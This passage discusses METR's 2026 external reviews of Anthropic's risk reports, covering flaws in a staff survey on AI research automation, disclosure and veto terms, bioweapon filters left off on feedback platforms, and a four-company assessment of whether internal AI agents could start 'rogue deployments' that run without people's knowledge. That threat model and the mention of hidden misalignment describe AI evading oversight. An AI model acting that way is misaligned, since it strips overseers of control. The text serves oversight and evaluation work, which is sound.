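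This survey is an attempt to record the builders' judgement, which the other documents seldom did. A researcher who works with a model every day may sense its limits without being able to cite a test that shows them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why so little of that judgement reached readers.

At first, 11 of the 16 people answered "unlikely", three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the published result, none of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

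The least worrying answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would tick that box if they each thought there was a 45 percent chance that the model could do the job, and they would also tick it if they each put the chance at 0.1 percent. Anthropic wanted to conclude that the risk was very low, but the survey could not distinguish between these two cases.

The follow-up made matters worse because corrections could only lower the total. Anyone who misread the question and gave too high an answer got a chance to correct it, but anyone who misread it the other way and ticked "unlikely" heard nothing more. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but employees may still find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form.

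Even a perfectly worded survey of this size would leave room for disagreement. If 17 percent of the research staff thought the model could do the job, the chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is

0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one of the five among those who said no, although that person never directly answered the question in the follow-up. The correct count was 15 people who put the chance below 50 percent and one who did not directly answer.

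METR needed inside information to find some of these problems but not others:

| METR's objection | Severity | What METR needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers every chance below 50 percent | Significant | The survey form, which Anthropic shared privately |
| One missing answer appeared as a "no" | Significant | Private correspondence |
| AI could speed up research dangerously before it automated all of it | Significant | The published argument |
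| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would become dangerous before other fields | Significant | The published argument |
| Employees may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | METR's earlier experiments with software developers |
| The form's title and headings hinted at the expected answer | Minor | The survey form |
| Anthropic questioned only the people with worrying answers | Minor | The public system card and private summaries |
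| The survey had only 16 responses | Minor | The published result |
| The report left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements | Minor | The survey form |

The objection about partial automation is especially damaging, and any reader of the report could have raised it. In METR's example, AI systems write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Progress could speed up enormously even though the people still had jobs.

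The objections that did require access mostly concern a staff survey form and the tally of answers, which Anthropic could have printed in an appendix. METR suggests equally ordinary fixes: a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer such as "<1% chance" or a space for any percentage. With those changes, the report would include more of the employees' judgement. The employees could still be wrong, and METR is particularly sceptical of people's guesses about what a model they have hardly used could do with better tools.

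Anthropic also sent METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes, an analysis of how staff used it, and its score on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that these added meaningful evidence of low risk. Examples of a model's mistakes are more useful to a reader than 16 ticks, because the reader can judge how serious the mistakes are.

METR (2026) nevertheless wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had to rely only on what Anthropic presented in the original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it released the model, so METR's agreement supports the company's estimate of the risk better than it supports the way the company reached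 it. Reviewers would have no record of public use for a model that a company never releases.

### Conditions of access and the August report

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review for confidential information before publication. In 2025 the two had an informal understanding that these checks were only meant to prevent leaks, and Anthropic changed nothing. For the 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which it did not use. METR reworded one minor objection in March to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5, and redacted nothing in May.

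Vetoing publication would have been awkward for Anthropic, because METR was free to say throughout that it was carrying out a review, and people would have wanted to know why it never appeared. Still, METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers reviewers better conditions. They would see a nearly complete report and could publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They could not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version hid too much.

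But the policy requires an outside review only when two conditions hold. The report must cover a model that Anthropic has judged capable of automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up, and the redactions must be so extensive that an outside researcher could not properly assess the conclusion. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are that extensive. Since April, the Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, has also been able to request a review itself.

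The condition about redactions fits METR's experience poorly. In the March review, the redactions hardly mattered, but METR repeatedly changed its opinion because of unpublished answers. A report with no redactions could still omit the questions in a staff survey, and the policy would not require Anthropic to let an outsider ask for them.

Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report, and he thought it should at least do so next time. The Risk Report does contain a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. It also covers Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model and does not plan to release. METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 was based partly on months of public use, which Model 2 will not have.

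Mowshowitz was impressed by how much Anthropic chose to disclose in the 186 pages, some of it alarming, but found many of its claims about hidden misalignment "hard to evaluate as an outsider". One disclosure, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), was that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access during that time.

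The filters were therefore still off on those platforms when Anthropic published its February report, whose summary lists them among the company's protections. METR had not reviewed the sections on biological weapons, and might not have found the problem by reading them, since a description of a filter does not show whether it is running. The NRC sent inspectors when it had the same difficulty with reactor operators' written descriptions of their design programmes.

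Anthropic has also committed to working with METR on an independent review of three cybersecurity incidents. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress asked whether Anthropic would publish METR's findings in full.

### An assessment of four companies

In February and March 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to make its own argument about risk, rather than review one that a company had written. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information.

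METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop. Although METR had not developed the agents or the companies' safeguards, this access allowed it to form its own view of both.

The conditions differed from those of the Anthropic reviews:

| | METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic | Four-company assessment | Anthropic's policy from July 2026 |
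|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the main argument | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic |
| What the company can keep out of print | Sensitive details, or the whole review | Any unpublished information about itself | Confidential information |
| How the company can avoid a review | By not offering one | By withdrawing silently before it approves the use of its information | By judging that its two conditions do not apply, unless the Trust requests a review |

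None of the four companies had the right to approve the final report, but METR acknowledges that they influenced it in other ways. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way.

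The NRC can also leave a weak criticism out of a report, but it does not need a reactor company's goodwill to get the next set of documents. METR stands by its conclusions and thinks future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

### Relying on what employees say

Much of what METR learned depended on what Anthropic's staff chose to tell it, and omissions can be harder to detect in an answer than in a report. When Anthropic left the survey form out of its report, METR could see that something was missing and ask for it. If an employee decides not to mention an odd test result, METR may not notice that anything is missing.

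Employees who talk to METR have less legal protection than an aircraft manufacturer's designees, whose employers cannot legally forbid them to speak to the FAA. California's SB 53 protects AI staff who report certain dangers to the authorities, but METR is a private organisation.

Written answers would reduce the dependence on private conversations. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read its replies to the assurance checklist. An employee who noticed a mistake could then raise it inside the company, without having to decide alone what they were allowed to tell an outsider.
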